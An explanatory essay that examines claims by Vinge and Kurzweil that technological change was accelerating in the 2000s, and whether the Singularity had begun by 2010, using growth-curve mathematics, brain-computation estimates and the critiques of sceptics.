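# Was technological change accelerating in the 2000s, and had the Singularity begun by about 2010?

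## What "accelerating" and "already begun" can mean

The technological Singularity is a hypothetical transition in which technology, above all machine intelligence, changes human life so much that people living before it cannot foresee what follows. In the 2000s several writers argued that technological change was speeding up, and that this transition was under way or would start before 2030. The best known were the mathematician and science-fiction novelist Vernor Vinge and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Neither dated the Singularity itself to 2010. Both made the weaker claim that its approach was already visible, which needs different evidence.

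### From one sentence to two Singularities

The word "singularity" came into the discussion through an obituary. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with his friend von Neumann, one of the founders of computing, about the "ever accelerating progress of technology". This progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as before. Ulam reported only this one sentence, in his own paraphrase, and gave no formula or date for the conversation. Von Neumann's own *Can We Survive Technology?* (1955) also describes an accelerating industrial revolution, but one that had run into a limit. Technology had always had wider territory to spread into, which provided a safety margin, and that room was running out.

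Later writers read more into Ulam's sentence than it contains. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, quoted it and remarked that von Neumann still seemed to have normal progress in mind. Vinge held that "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity", which he saw as the creation of intelligence greater than human, after which people cannot foresee events. The British mathematician I. J. Good had described the mechanism in 1965. A machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a cleverer successor, and so on. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, read the same sentence as a statement that human progress is exponential, though Ulam named no growth law. His Singularity is a future period, which he dated to about 2045, when technology changes so fast that it irreversibly transforms human life.

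So Vinge used "Singularity" to mean an event with a particular cause, while Kurzweil used it to mean a pace of change. That pace could occur without the event. Vinge considered that case, called it a glut of technical riches, and did not count it as a Singularity. The term has other meanings too. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, listed nine meanings in the literature and noted that Vinge's essay alone uses several.

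### Three kinds of acceleration

In the loosest sense a quantity accelerates when its yearly gain grows. Every exponential passes this test. Its formula is

X(t) = X₀ · e^(gt)

where X₀ is the starting level, g the growth rate and t the time in years. The gain is always the same percentage of a growing total, and the doubling time stays fixed at ln 2 / g, or roughly 70 divided by the percentage rate. The computer scientist Ed Felten, who describes himself as a Singularity sceptic, gives homely cases in Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*. A bank balance that earns 1% a year doubles in about 70 years, and an economy that grows at 3% doubles in about 23. The savings account pays more interest every year than the year before, and it is hardly a runaway process.

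A stricter sense requires the percentage growth rate itself to rise, so that doubling times shorten. This is superexponential growth. One simple version is

X(t) = X₀ · exp[(g/k)(e^(kt) − 1)]

in which the growth rate starts at g and then itself grows at the rate k. Kurzweil calls this "double" exponential growth. It becomes very steep, but it has a finite value at every date.

Hyperbolic growth does not. Its formula is

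X(t) = C / (T − t)

where C is a constant and T a fixed date at which the curve reaches infinity. The growth rate at any moment is 1/(T − t), and each doubling takes half of whatever time is left. With fifty years to go, the first doubling takes 25 years, the next 12.5, the one after that 6.25.

Sandberg discusses an equation, X′ = gX^φ, that can produce both the exponential and the hyperbola. X is the stock of knowledge, X′ is the speed at which it grows, and the exponent φ expresses how strongly existing knowledge helps to produce more. If φ is 1, growth is exponential. If φ is above 1, the curve reaches infinity at a finite date, and φ = 2 gives the hyperbola above. If φ is below 1, the percentage growth rate declines.

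A small change in a growth equation can turn a steep curve into one that reaches infinity in a finite time. Hans Moravec, a roboticist who tried to put Vinge's idea into equations, found that X′ = (1 + log X)·X gives a double exponential, which always stays finite, while squaring the logarithm gives a true mathematical singularity. It is hard to imagine a record of technical progress precise enough to tell the two curves apart.

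All three curves in the table below start at 100 with a growth rate of 2% a year. Each cell gives the level and, in brackets, the growth rate at that moment.

| Year | Exponential | Superexponential (the rate itself grows 2% a year) | Hyperbolic (T = year 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 (2%) | 100 (2%) | 100 (2%) |
| 10 | 122 (2%) | 125 (2.4%) | 125 (2.5%) |
| 20 | 149 (2%) | 164 (3.0%) | 167 (3.3%) |
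| 30 | 182 (2%) | 228 (3.6%) | 250 (5%) |
| 40 | 223 (2%) | 341 (4.5%) | 500 (10%) |
| 49 | 266 (2%) | 528 (5.3%) | 5,000 (100%) |
| 50 | 272 (2%) | 557 (5.4%) | no finite value |

In the exponential column, each decade adds more than the last (22, then 27, 33 and 40), so someone who has only those figures can correctly say that change is accelerating, even though the growth rate is constant. If they then say that the *rate* of change is accelerating, most listeners will picture the middle column. If they conclude that the curve turns vertical around year 50, they are describing the hyperbola, which none of their figures support. Early data will not reveal the mistake, because the three curves are still within 3% of one another after ten years.

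On a chart with linear axes, the last stretch of any exponential looks almost vertical. Kevin Kelly pointed out in his 2006 essay *The Singularity Is Always Near*, published in The Technium, that this happens wherever the chart stops. In his example, if Benjamin Franklin had plotted the same trend in 1800, the curve would have looked almost vertical in 1800. Moving the starting date of an exponential with growth rate g by s years multiplies the whole curve by e^(gs) and leaves its shape unchanged. An exponential therefore has no "knee", Kurzweil's word for the stage at which the trend becomes noticeable, except relative to the scale of a chart or to what people happen to notice.

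In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) conceded that an exponential looks the same everywhere and said that he had never meant infinity; his metaphor was the event horizon of a black hole, past which it is hard to see. But he argued that later doublings have larger consequences. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, doubled from 10,000 nodes to 20,000, only a few thousand scientists took an interest. A later doubling from 10 million to 20 million looked identical on a logarithmic chart but changed far more of the world. This seems fair, but it moves the claim from the growth rate to the effects, which then need their own measure.

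People also disagree about whether anything real grows faster than exponentially for long. Felten thought that virtually nothing does. Paul Christiano replied in a comment under the post that almost every measure of human output has done so over the long run, even if world output has grown roughly exponentially since 1950. A hyperbolic fit can still be useful even though real quantities can't become infinite. Sandberg compares the infinity to the singularities in theories of gravity, which mark the point where the theory stops applying. On this reading, a good hyperbolic fit implies that the trend will break at some point before T, but gives no information about what comes next.

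### Why a ceiling stays hidden

Growth that uses up anything physical must slow eventually. Sandberg gives about the most generous limit there is. A civilisation that expands at the speed of light gains room only as the cube of time, and exponential growth eventually outpaces that. It is less clear whether growth in knowledge must also slow. In either case, we can't tell how high a limit is just from knowing that it exists.

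The standard model of growth under a ceiling is the logistic curve, or S-curve:

X′ = rX(1 − X/K), with the solution X(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t−m)))

K is the ceiling, r the initial growth rate and m the year in which the curve reaches half of K. If x is the level that unchecked exponential growth would have reached, as a share of the ceiling, then the logistic is at x/(1 + x) of the ceiling. While x is small, the denominator is almost 1 and the two curves are nearly identical. When the logistic is at 1% of its ceiling, the exponential is at 1.01%. When the logistic is at 10%, the exponential is at 11%. When the logistic is at 50%, the exponential is at 100%, and the difference is obvious. The exponential doubles only a little over three times while the logistic rises from 10% to 50%, which takes about six years for a technology that doubles every two years.

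Suppose a quantity growing exponentially without limit would have reached 100 by now. A logistic curve with the same early growth would have reached 91 if its ceiling were 1,000, and 99 if its ceiling were 10,000. A measurement error of 10% is enough to hide this tenfold difference in the ceiling.

*Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) explains why early data are a poor guide to where an S-curve, or sigmoid, will level off. They contain plenty of information about what drives growth but almost none about what will slow it, so slight noise makes the ceiling hugely uncertain. For some families of curves, even perfect early data would not help. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation* studied the Zika outbreaks in Brazil in 2015 and 2016, and found that estimates of the final number of cases settled down only once the data ran slightly past the turning point. Earlier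 in the outbreaks, it helped to know that mosquitoes become scarce in Brazil from May, so the turning point probably had to come before then. For a technology, the equivalent knowledge would be of a physical or economic limit.

The sceptic's S-curve is no safer a bet than the exponential. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of methods, reports the view that no estimate of a ceiling made before the curve's midpoint should be trusted. It adds that fitting programs tend to flatten the curve as early and as low as the procedure allows, and it advises preferring the fit with the highest ceiling. Extending the exponential may overshoot wildly, but fitting a logistic to the same young trend will often predict the end of growth too soon.

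The percentage growth rate is a better test than the shape of the curve. On a logistic it equals r(1 − X/K), which falls from the start, though imperceptibly at first, while the yearly gain keeps rising until the midpoint. A technology on an S-curve therefore accelerates in the loosest sense for the first half of its rise, but never in the stricter sense of a rising percentage rate. A percentage rate that climbs for many years is evidence against a single S-curve, while a steady one fits both an exponential and an S-curve still far below its ceiling. But a field may contain many S-curves. Sandberg cites Meyer and Vallée, who argued that growth in fields such as power, speed and typesetting was probably hyperbolic overall, although each individual technology followed its own logistic. If they were right, one technology can level off without slowing the field as a whole.

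### What it would take for the Singularity to have begun

"The Singularity has begun" may mean that the event has happened. In Vinge's sense, this requires that an intelligence greater than human already exist, and proving that would take tests or achievements, not a growth curve. Sandberg doubts that historical data on the rate of change can support or refute an intelligence explosion at all, because such data describe large processes already running, and an explosion could start from an invention that no earlier trend reflects.

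"Already begun" may instead mean that a long period has opened, as historians say the Industrial Revolution had begun while most people still worked the land. This reading suits Kurzweil's definition better. The evidence for it would have to include a boundary stated in advance, growth rates that differ on either side of it, and enough later years to rule out a temporary change. Robert Aunger, whose work Sandberg summarises, predicted that the next great transition in history would start near 2010 and last 20 to 25 years. But he also argued that such transitions had stopped getting shorter a century ago, and that this ruled out a technological singularity. Kelly argues that people inside a transition cannot perceive it, and that only those who come later can. If he is right, nobody in 2005 could have known whether one had begun, though two further decades of data ought to help.

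The weakest reading, and the closest to what Vinge and Kurzweil wrote about their own time, is that the causes of a Singularity are visibly at work. The evidence must show that the supposed cause operates and that it leads to a Singularity rather than merely to better computers, since computers were improving in 1960 too. Such a claim is worth little unless its author names something that would count against it. For Vinge, that would have been hardware performance curves beginning to level off in the early 2000s.

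A reader should therefore know what any series of figures offered as proof counts, whether transistors, patents, people, dollars or events that an author picked out as important. The reader should also know what the count is divided by. If inventions double while the number of inventors doubles, output per inventor has not changed, and a count per decade can rise while the count per head falls. The next things to check are whether the percentage growth rate rose in the 2000s or was only high, and what the series has done since. Forecasters in 2005 had to guess at the latter, but about twenty more years of data are now available.

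## Vinge's dates of 2005 to 2030 and his report of 2010

In 1993 Vinge predicted when the Singularity would happen, and he returned to the forecast several times in the 2000s. In his essays and talks, he described what he expected to see beforehand and how much of it he thought he had seen by 2010.

### The argument of 1993

Vinge (1993) argued that computer hardware had improved along an "amazingly steady curve" for decades, and based on that trend he expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. He saw four ways this could happen. Engineers might build a superhumanly intelligent computer, or a large network might "wake up" together with its users. The interface between a person and a computer might become so close that the pair would count as superhuman. Or biologists might improve the human brain.

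Next, he argued that such an intelligence would speed up progress. Animals adapt no faster than natural selection allows. People can try out actions in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that ran these trials even faster would speed up progress again, and it could design its own successors, as in Good's argument, in less and less time.

Vinge also thought that nobody would hold back. Every advance in automation gives its owner an advantage, "economic, military, even artistic", so a government that banned the work would only ensure that someone else did it first. This argument is about motives and can't show that the Singularity is possible. Vinge himself said that it would happen if it could.

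Charles Platt had pointed out to Vinge that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like Vinge's for thirty years. A forecast that is always thirty years away can never be tested, so Vinge gave specific dates, writing that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge gave no calculation for 2005 or 2030, but he described a workshop that the company Thinking Machines held in August 1992. Most participants agreed with Moravec that hardware would match the human brain in 10 to 40 years, or between 2002 and 2032. A minority thought that the largest computers were already within a factor of 1,000 of the brain's power. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people believed, so that computers might fall short by a factor of ten billion. If computers double in power every two years, a gap of 1,000 takes about 20 years to close and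 a gap of ten billion about 66. Vinge's range therefore makes sense only if the second minority was wrong.

As of October 2026, the range has four years left, and people disagree about whether any existing AI system counts as more intelligent than humans.

### How much hardware makes a brain

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) estimated the computing power needed to match the brain by starting from the retina, nervous tissue whose function engineers had learned to imitate. The retina handles about ten images a second, each of a million points. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect an edge or a movement at one point, so matching the retina takes about a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it should take about 100 trillion (10¹⁴) instructions a second.

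Moravec checked this estimate against Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its chess chips did the work of a computer with about a thirtieth of the estimated power. Moravec thought it plausible that a human brain plays chess at a thirtieth of its full efficiency, so the two figures agreed. This is a weak check because he had no independent evidence for that fraction. *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* calls the whole estimate "a risky extrapolation that must serve until something better emerges".

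Moravec had also raised his target. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled that he had begun in the 1970s with a figure a hundred times lower. Others arrived at higher figures. *The Singularity* (Zorpette and Horgan, 2008), part of a June 2008 special report on the subject in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, gave an estimate that multiplies the number of synapses, the connections between neurons, by how often they fire. The table compares these figures with the speed of a petaflops computer, which does 10¹⁵ calculations a second. Vinge cited such machines in 2010.

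| Estimate of the brain's power | Method | Operations per second | A petaflops machine has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, early 1970s | switching operations in the brain | 10¹² | 1,000 times as much |
| Moravec, mid-1980s | retina, scaled up by number of neurons | 10¹³ | 100 times as much |
| Moravec, 1998 | retina, scaled up by volume | 10¹⁴ | 10 times as much |
| Zorpette and Horgan, 2008 | synapses times firing rate | 10¹⁶ | a tenth as much |

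The neurobiologist Steven Rose told Horgan that even the last figure might be many orders of magnitude too low, because he suspected that genes and hormones also take part in the computation. In 2010, one could therefore believe either that the largest machines had passed the brain or that they were still far short of it.

Moravec didn't expect those machines to produce AI anyway. He asked why anyone would tie up a twenty-million-dollar computer to make one artificial human when millions of real ones were available. He cared more about when the same power would cost about $1,000, which he expected in the 2020s. Foresight Institute's *early retirement how soon* estimated that a personal computer of 2008 matched a brain of about a tenth of a gram. A human brain weighs 15,000 times as much, a gap of about 14 doublings. Personal computers would close that gap in 2022 if their power doubled every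 year, or in 2036 if it doubled every two years.

### Why the software may not follow

Moravec's figure is the computing power that efficient programs would need to match the brain. People had written such programs only for the retina, which by his own ratio makes up 0.001% of the brain.

He did have a reason to think that programs would come. Around 1990, when common computers ran 10 million instructions a second, programs that read printed text relied on people to write rules for letter shapes. Machines ten times faster allowed programs to learn unusual typefaces from examples instead. This seems a good argument, but the examples stopped at about a millionth of the power he was aiming for. His own adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, thought instead that the computers of the early 1970s were already fast enough and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs. If McCarthy was right,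 the growth of computer power cannot be used to date the Singularity.

Vinge took a position between theirs. He wrote in 1993 that software would probably take many false starts, so thinking machines would arrive only after hardware had become much more powerful than the brain. On this view, they were unlikely to arrive before hardware matched the brain, but could arrive any number of years afterward.

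Ten years later he took the problem more seriously. Vinge (2013), in *Technological Singularity*, a reprint of the essay with comments he had added in 2003, still calls the range of dates reasonable. But he now thought that the original had missed the strongest argument against a Singularity. People might build hardware with enough raw power and never manage to organise it into a mind. He put this as a half-joking law, in which the greatest possible effectiveness of software, S, grows only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware, H:

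S = a · ln H, and if H = H₀ · e^(gt), then S = a · ln H₀ + a·g·t

Here a is a constant, and g is the growth rate of the hardware. When hardware grows exponentially, software then improves linearly. Each doubling of the hardware improves software by the same amount, so software would not accelerate even in the loosest sense.

By 2008 Vinge was basing his forecast less directly on the hardware trend. His article "Signs of the Singularity", in the IEEE Spectrum report, replied to the philosopher Alfred Nordmann, whose *Singular Simplicity* (2008) had called the story of the Singularity simple and wrong. Vinge agreed that forecasting outright from trends invites embarrassment. He claimed only that two trends raised the possibility of a Singularity: life's long tendency towards complexity, and the exponential improvement of hardware, which makes other things possible. Yet he stood by the date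 of 2030, barring a catastrophe. He had derived his 1993 estimate of thirty years from the hardware trend, so if that trend could no longer support a forecast, it is hard to see what still supported the date.

### What failure would look like

In the 1993 essay, the levelling-off of hardware that would count against a Singularity would happen because engineers could not automate the design work needed for further improvement. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007), Vinge described how software failures could lead to the same result. In this scenario, large projects that try to use the new hardware fail, some so badly that no amount of money can disguise it. Customers then see no reason to buy faster machines, manufacturers slow down, and Moore's law, the steady doubling of components on a chip, fails without having met a physical barrier. Research on materials also stagnates.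 Data storage is among the last things to stop improving because its structure is simple and regular. People end up with excellent entertainment and enormous databases that no software can properly exploit.

Vinge called this period the Age of Failed Dreams, and pictured elderly nerds in 2040 asking where the Singularity was. He described three possible futures after it. In the first, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War returns. In the second, which he called the Golden Age, population declines gently and everyone reaches a high standard of living. In the third, the Wheel of Time, civilisation repeatedly collapses and recovers. He found this third future much more plausible than the Golden Age.

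Vinge still regarded the Singularity as the most likely non-catastrophic outcome. That could be true even if the Singularity would probably not happen, for example if catastrophe had a 50% chance, the Singularity 20% and three other futures 10% each. His claim that he would be surprised to see 2030 pass without a Singularity is much stronger, and he continued to make both claims.

Some of his symptoms took a long time to become informative. One was that writing software would remain the work of software engineers. That was true in 2010, but it would also have been true shortly before a breakthrough.

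### The talk of July 2010

Vinge (2010) reported on his forecast at a conference on applications of AI on 15 July that year. His friends kept asking whether the Singularity was on schedule, and he told the audience that the dates he gave in 1993, 2005 to 2030, still stood. He thought people knew no more than before about life after the Singularity but might know more about the run-up to it. He discussed four routes to the Singularity.

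The first was AI. Computers had reached petaflops speeds and seemed to be keeping to Moravec's hardware chart. Vinge saw the "starkest evidence" of progress in the way computer-run models and Bayesian methods, which revise probabilities as data arrive, had taken over the sciences. He expected the next few years of work on self-driving cars and machine translation to be "profoundly interesting". He thought researchers would eventually achieve everything the optimists had hoped for, and that if they failed, the problems they couldn't solve would be revealing.

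Vinge reported no particular achievement in amplifying human intelligence. He borrowed the writer David Brin's picture of a computer as an extra layer of the brain, with the organic part supplying desires and goals. But he said that people plus the cloud (computing and data they reach over the internet) were already bringing "radical intellectual change" to human culture. There are only a few billion people, but he saw much more room for growth on the machine side.

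His last route was what he called Digital Gaia, a fine-grained network of sensors, processors and devices that act on their surroundings, spread through people's belongings and bodies. His 2010 judgment that it was a credible path to the Singularity concerned only where it might lead.

Vinge said that watching all this from year to year felt like seeing "not a trend, but an avalanche". He had long compared the Singularity to the rise of humans among the animals, but he now thought that "what is happening now" might be more like the Cambrian Explosion, when a great variety of complex life forms appeared about half a billion years ago.

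### Do several routes make it likelier?

Vinge called the breadth of these projects one of the strongest arguments for a Singularity. If the routes are independent, the arithmetic supports him. Suppose that each of four has a 20% chance of success by 2030. The chance that at least one succeeds is then

1 − 0.8⁴ = 59%

But they are not independent. In 1993 Vinge said that three of his four routes depended on better hardware, and in 2003 he added that the biological one did too, indirectly. Suppose that hardware has an even chance of improving enough, and that each route has a 40% chance if it does and none if it doesn't. Each still has a 20% chance overall, but the chance of at least one success falls to

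0.5 × (1 − 0.6⁴) = 44%

This total can never pass 50%, however many routes one adds. Several routes also depend on solving the same software problem, which limits their total in the same way. The number of routes depends partly on how one sorts them, and splitting one in two doesn't make it more likely to succeed. Vinge listed five in 2008, when he counted biomedical improvement of the brain and human-computer interfaces separately, and four in 2010.

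Some of the routes also make the event easier to claim. Vinge wrote in 1993 that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, he called humanity as a whole "already a greater-than-human source of wisdom". His definition in 2007 and 2010 requires creatures who surpass people in every intellectual and creative dimension, though a looser one would mean the Singularity had happened before he forecast it. It's hard to say how anyone would test a network of people and machines against his standard, and in 2008 he conceded that this route would leave the most room to argue over whether the event had happened. Including it may slightly raise the forecast's chance of success, but it also makes failure in 2030 harder to establish.

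### Signs of a Singularity or of ordinary progress

The signs Vinge reported in 2010 could also appear in the futures he described without a Singularity. People in one of these, the Age of Failed Dreams, have very powerful hardware, so petaflops machines rule out only an early stall. They also have vast databases, and scientists with cheap computing will use statistical models whether or not a greater intelligence is coming. The combination of people and the cloud is also compatible with a future without a Singularity, because Vinge named the internet in 2007 as a force that favoured another of these futures, the Golden Age.

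Vinge's 1993 essay had listed symptoms that would better distinguish a coming Singularity from ordinary progress: automation would replace higher- and higher-level jobs until true technological unemployment arrived, and even the most radical ideas would quickly become commonplace. In 2010 he reported neither, and he gave no rate of change that could distinguish acceleration from a steady trend. He cited "hundreds of thousands" of serious researchers at work on the four routes, but that figure doesn't show whether they were achieving more each year. On this evidence, progress in 2010 looks rapid but ordinary, and the forecast remained open.

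### Had it already begun?

In 2010 Vinge spoke of a run-up and of an "upcoming era", not of a Singularity that had already begun. In his 2005 talk he distinguished a soft takeoff, which takes years and whose beginning and end people may dispute, from a hard takeoff, which might take less than 100 hours and come without obvious precursors. Nobody could settle a claim made in 2010 that a soft takeoff had begun, and the signs of 2010 tell us little about how close a hard takeoff is.

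In 2008 Vinge leaned towards a hard takeoff. Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge’s Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum* quotes him imagining a research group whose experiment "finally gets things right" and transforms the world within hours. He based this partly on how fast malicious software can spread. This is hard to reconcile with his 2010 talk. In 2005 he had used an avalanche as an image for a disaster that comes with hardly any warning, but in 2010 he described one he could watch from year to year.

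In another article in the 2008 IEEE Spectrum report, Tekla Perry comes closer to saying that the Singularity had begun. She wrote that Kurzweil and the MIT professor Neil Gershenfeld both believed that we were on its event horizon. Gershenfeld worked on building programmable computation into physical objects, and was describing the disappearance of the boundary between bits and atoms, which he expected, rather than superhuman intelligence. Kurzweil thought that he might just live long enough to see computers far smarter than people, so in Vinge's sense the Singularity was still ahead.

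The MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks, also in Zorpette and Horgan, thought the Singularity would be a period rather than an event, with machines growing gradually more intelligent from the mildly intelligent systems of the day. On that view, any starting date is partly a matter of choice, though Brooks strongly suspected that machines with recognisably human intelligence would not exist before 2030. He also raised the possibility that one already existed, unnoticed, on Google's servers. At a conference in 2007, he asked Peter Norvig, a senior scientist at the company, whether anything unexpected had emerged in its network. Norvig replied they had seen nothing like that.

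## Kurzweil's claim that the early stages had been reached

Kurzweil gave a number for the speed of change, which Vinge's report of 2010 did not. He held that the overall rate of technical progress, which he called the paradigm-shift rate, doubles about every decade. In 2005 he wrote that the transition to the Singularity had entered its early stages. He also published hundreds of dated forecasts, many of them for dates that have now passed.

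### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001) argued in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that technological progress accelerates because people use the tools of one stage to build the next, and better tools bring faster progress. He added that as a technology becomes more cost-effective, people invest more in it, which raises the growth rate itself. In his account, any one method, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip, eventually reaches its limits. Engineers then switch to a new method, which Kurzweil called a paradigm shift, and growth continues.

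The effects of better tools and of more investment fit into one equation. If X is the capability of a technology, R the resources people spend on improving it and c a constant, then

X′ = c · R · X

With constant spending, X grows exponentially. If spending grows by a steady percentage each year, the growth rate of X rises with it, and X follows Kurzweil's "double" exponential. This is a reason to expect the stricter kind of acceleration, but only while spending keeps growing. An industry that makes up 0.1% of the economy can increase its spending this way for a long time, but one that makes up 10% can multiply its share by ten at most, and after that its spending can grow no faster than the economy.

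The equation also assumes that improvements don't get harder to find. If they do, the exponent on X is below 1, as in Sandberg's equation, and the percentage growth rate may fall despite the better tools.

It is harder to see why a new method should always turn up. Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, gave the example of vacuum tubes. When engineers could no longer make them smaller and cheaper in the 1950s, there was pressure to find a replacement, and the transistor began its own S-curve. He expected three-dimensional chips to take over from Moore's law in the same way. But pressure only gives people a motive to look for a new method. It doesn't guarantee that one exists.

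Kurzweil accepted that computing has limits and thought it would reach them late in this century. In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson credits him with knowing that every exponential is really an S-curve or something like it. Aaronson disagreed with him about how progress towards those limits happens. Kurzweil saw steady progress with occasional setbacks, while Aaronson saw "a few fragile and improbable victories" against a background of malice, stupidity and greed.

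Kurzweil also narrowed the scope of the law. In 2001 he applied it to technology in general and to biological evolution. In 2010 he wrote that it does not apply to technologies that don't process information, such as men's razors, which had gone from one blade to two to four but would not necessarily go to eight. He added that medicine had progressed only linearly until it became an information technology. This version is easier to defend, but the rate that supposedly doubles every decade is the *overall* rate of technical progress. Fast growth in computing supports that claim only if computing speeds up everything else. Kurzweil thought it would. Long Now Foundation's *Kurzweil's Law* (2005), a summary of his talk that September, quotes him as saying that "information technology is encompassing everything."

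### Early stages in 2005, the Singularity in 2045

In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) wrote, "We are now in the early stages of this transition." He did not mean that the Singularity had begun. In the same chapter, he divides the history of the universe into six epochs and says the Singularity will begin with the fifth, when human intelligence merges with technology.

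In *Reinventing humanity*, Kurzweil (2006) expected the main breakthroughs in nanotechnology around 2025, AI that exceeds human thinking in 2029, and machine intelligence far beyond biological intelligence by the mid-2040s. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes his prediction that in 2045 people will "multiply our effective intelligence a billion fold" by merging with the intelligence they have created. On these dates, the early stages would last for decades.

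In support, Kurzweil wrote that both the paradigm-shift rate and the power of information technology were beginning to reach the "knee of the curve". In 2006 he added that society was in the early stages of a genetics revolution, and that revolutions in nanotechnology and robotics would follow. The genetics claim is more concrete, but a genetics revolution would look the same in its early years whether or not the other two followed.

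Kurzweil's arithmetic fits the phrase "early stages". If the rate of progress doubles every decade, the years from 2000 to 2010 contribute only about 5% of the progress made between 2000 and 2045. But the first decade of any 45-year period on that curve contributes the same share, so by this measure 1910 was also an early stage of the progress made between 1900 and 1945.

### How to get 20,000 years into a century

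Kurzweil's most quoted figure is that the 21st century will bring about 20,000 years of progress, compared with about 20 in the 20th. Fehlinger (2000), who had heard Kurzweil make the claim at a trade show that summer, explained in *Re: Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos* that each of these years means the progress made in one calendar year at the rate of the year 2000.

If t is the number of years after 2000, the rate is 2^(t/10). Adding it up continuously gives

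21st century: (10/ln 2) × (2¹⁰ − 1) ≈ 14,800 years

20th century: (10/ln 2) × (1 − 2⁻¹⁰) ≈ 14 years

To get close to Kurzweil's numbers, one has to treat each decade as if it ran from start to finish at the rate it reaches only at its end:

21st century: 10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years

20th century: 10 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + … + 1/512) ≈ 20 years

Kurzweil also said that a century of progress would take only 25 years. The same shortcut gives exactly that figure, with 20 years of progress in the first decade, 40 in the second and 40 in the next five years. The continuous sum gives 30 years. The shortcut overstates total progress for the 21st century by about 40%, but this hardly matters, because both methods give the 21st century 1,024 times as much progress as the 20th.

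Kurzweil also wrote that the next twenty years of progress would take 14 years, and the twenty after that only seven. Bess, in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, continues the series with "and so on" and finds the result absurd. If the time halved at every step, the total would be 14 + 7 + 3.5 + … = 28 years, and progress would follow a hyperbola and become infinite in 2028. But Kurzweil claimed exponential growth, so Bess's objection doesn't apply to his claim. On an exponential, successive twenty-year blocks of progress take 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years, and their total grows without limit, so progress never becomes infinite at any finite date.

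What matters far more is the doubling time. The table adds up progress continuously, in years at the rate of 2000.

| Rate of progress doubles every | 20th century | 21st century |
|---|---|---|
| never (constant rate) | 100 | 100 |
| 20 years | 28 | 890 |
| 15 years | 21 | 2,200 |
| 10 years | 14 | 14,800 |
| 7 years | 10 | 200,000 |

A doubling time of 20 years instead of 10 cuts the result to about a sixteenth. Choosing between the rows would require a measurement of progress.

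### What is a year of progress?

Kurzweil did not say how to measure a year of progress. In 2001 he estimated that the 20th century amounted to about 25 years of progress, and in 2005 he estimated about 20, so there is no way to check which estimate is closer.

Without a definition, it is also unclear which kind of acceleration Kurzweil was claiming. Suppose technology is a stock, like the sum of human knowledge, and progress is what each year adds to it. If the yearly addition doubles every decade, the stock grows by a constant 7% a year, which is acceleration only in the loosest sense. By the same accounting, an economy growing at a steady 3% a year would achieve about 600 years of growth in a century, if each of those years is counted at the first year's amount.

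Econlib (2005) interpreted the claim differently, arguing that if the rate of innovation doubles every decade, productivity growth should double too. American productivity grew by 1.6% a year between 1960 and 1992. If that rate doubled every decade, it would be 3.2% after one decade and 6.4% after two, which is superexponential growth. The post also asked how anyone would know we were on such a path until we were almost at the end of it.

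In Princeton CITP's *How Much Progress?*, Felten disputed Kurzweil's figure of 20,000 years. He was responding to a remark Kurzweil had made at the PopTech conference, which Shelton (2002), in *Ray Kurzweil*, had picked up from the journalist Dan Gillmor. The figure had sounded roughly plausible to Felten at first, but he worked out that it implied a doubling every ten years, so that people had made as much progress between 1992 and 2002 as between 1,000,000 BC and 1992. He thought this could not be right under any definition of progress as an advance in knowledge, understanding or well-being.

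His result holds for every exponential, because the latest doubling always adds as much as everything before it. Kurzweil's best defence would be that the doubling time used to be longer, as he believed, but that would make the earlier total only modestly larger. He wrote that the first twenty years of the 20th century brought more advancement than the whole of the 19th, which, if growth was exponential, requires a doubling time of about 20 years or less. Even if the rate had doubled only every 20 years up to 1992, all earlier progress would total only twice that of the following decade.

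One could instead measure progress in a unit for which Felten's result is true, such as the number of transistors ever made, which has doubled much faster than once a decade. But a "year of progress" would then mean a year of making transistors, and few people would say that ten years of making transistors outweigh farming, writing and medicine.

### A knee that moves with the chart

Kurzweil's case for "early stages" in 2005 depended on the knee of the curve, but the place where an exponential seems to bend depends on the chart. On a square chart that covers W years and is just tall enough for the last value, an exponential seems to turn upwards where its slope reaches 45 degrees. If the growth rate is g, this point lies

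ln(gW)/g years before the right-hand edge.

The knee, or bend, of the same exponential curve falls in different years depending on the period the chart covers. If a quantity doubles every ten years, a 100-year chart of it has its knee 28 years before the end. The knee is in 1972 on a chart from 1900 to 2000, in 2022 on a chart from 1950 to 2050, and in 2072 on a chart from 2000 to 2100. Shortening the first chart to cover only 1950 to 2000 moves its knee to 1982. Kurzweil's own illustration marks a "knee of curve" on a time axis that runs from 0 to 10, with no years on it.

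Readers noticed this at once. *Singularity is near* (2005), a blog post by someone who had reached page 10 of the book, quoted the investor Steve Jurvetson's observation that if you replot the curve five years later, the knee will have moved forward five years. Kelly has not changed his mind. When he reposted his essay in The Technium after twenty years, he called the technological singularity "an ongoing illusion".

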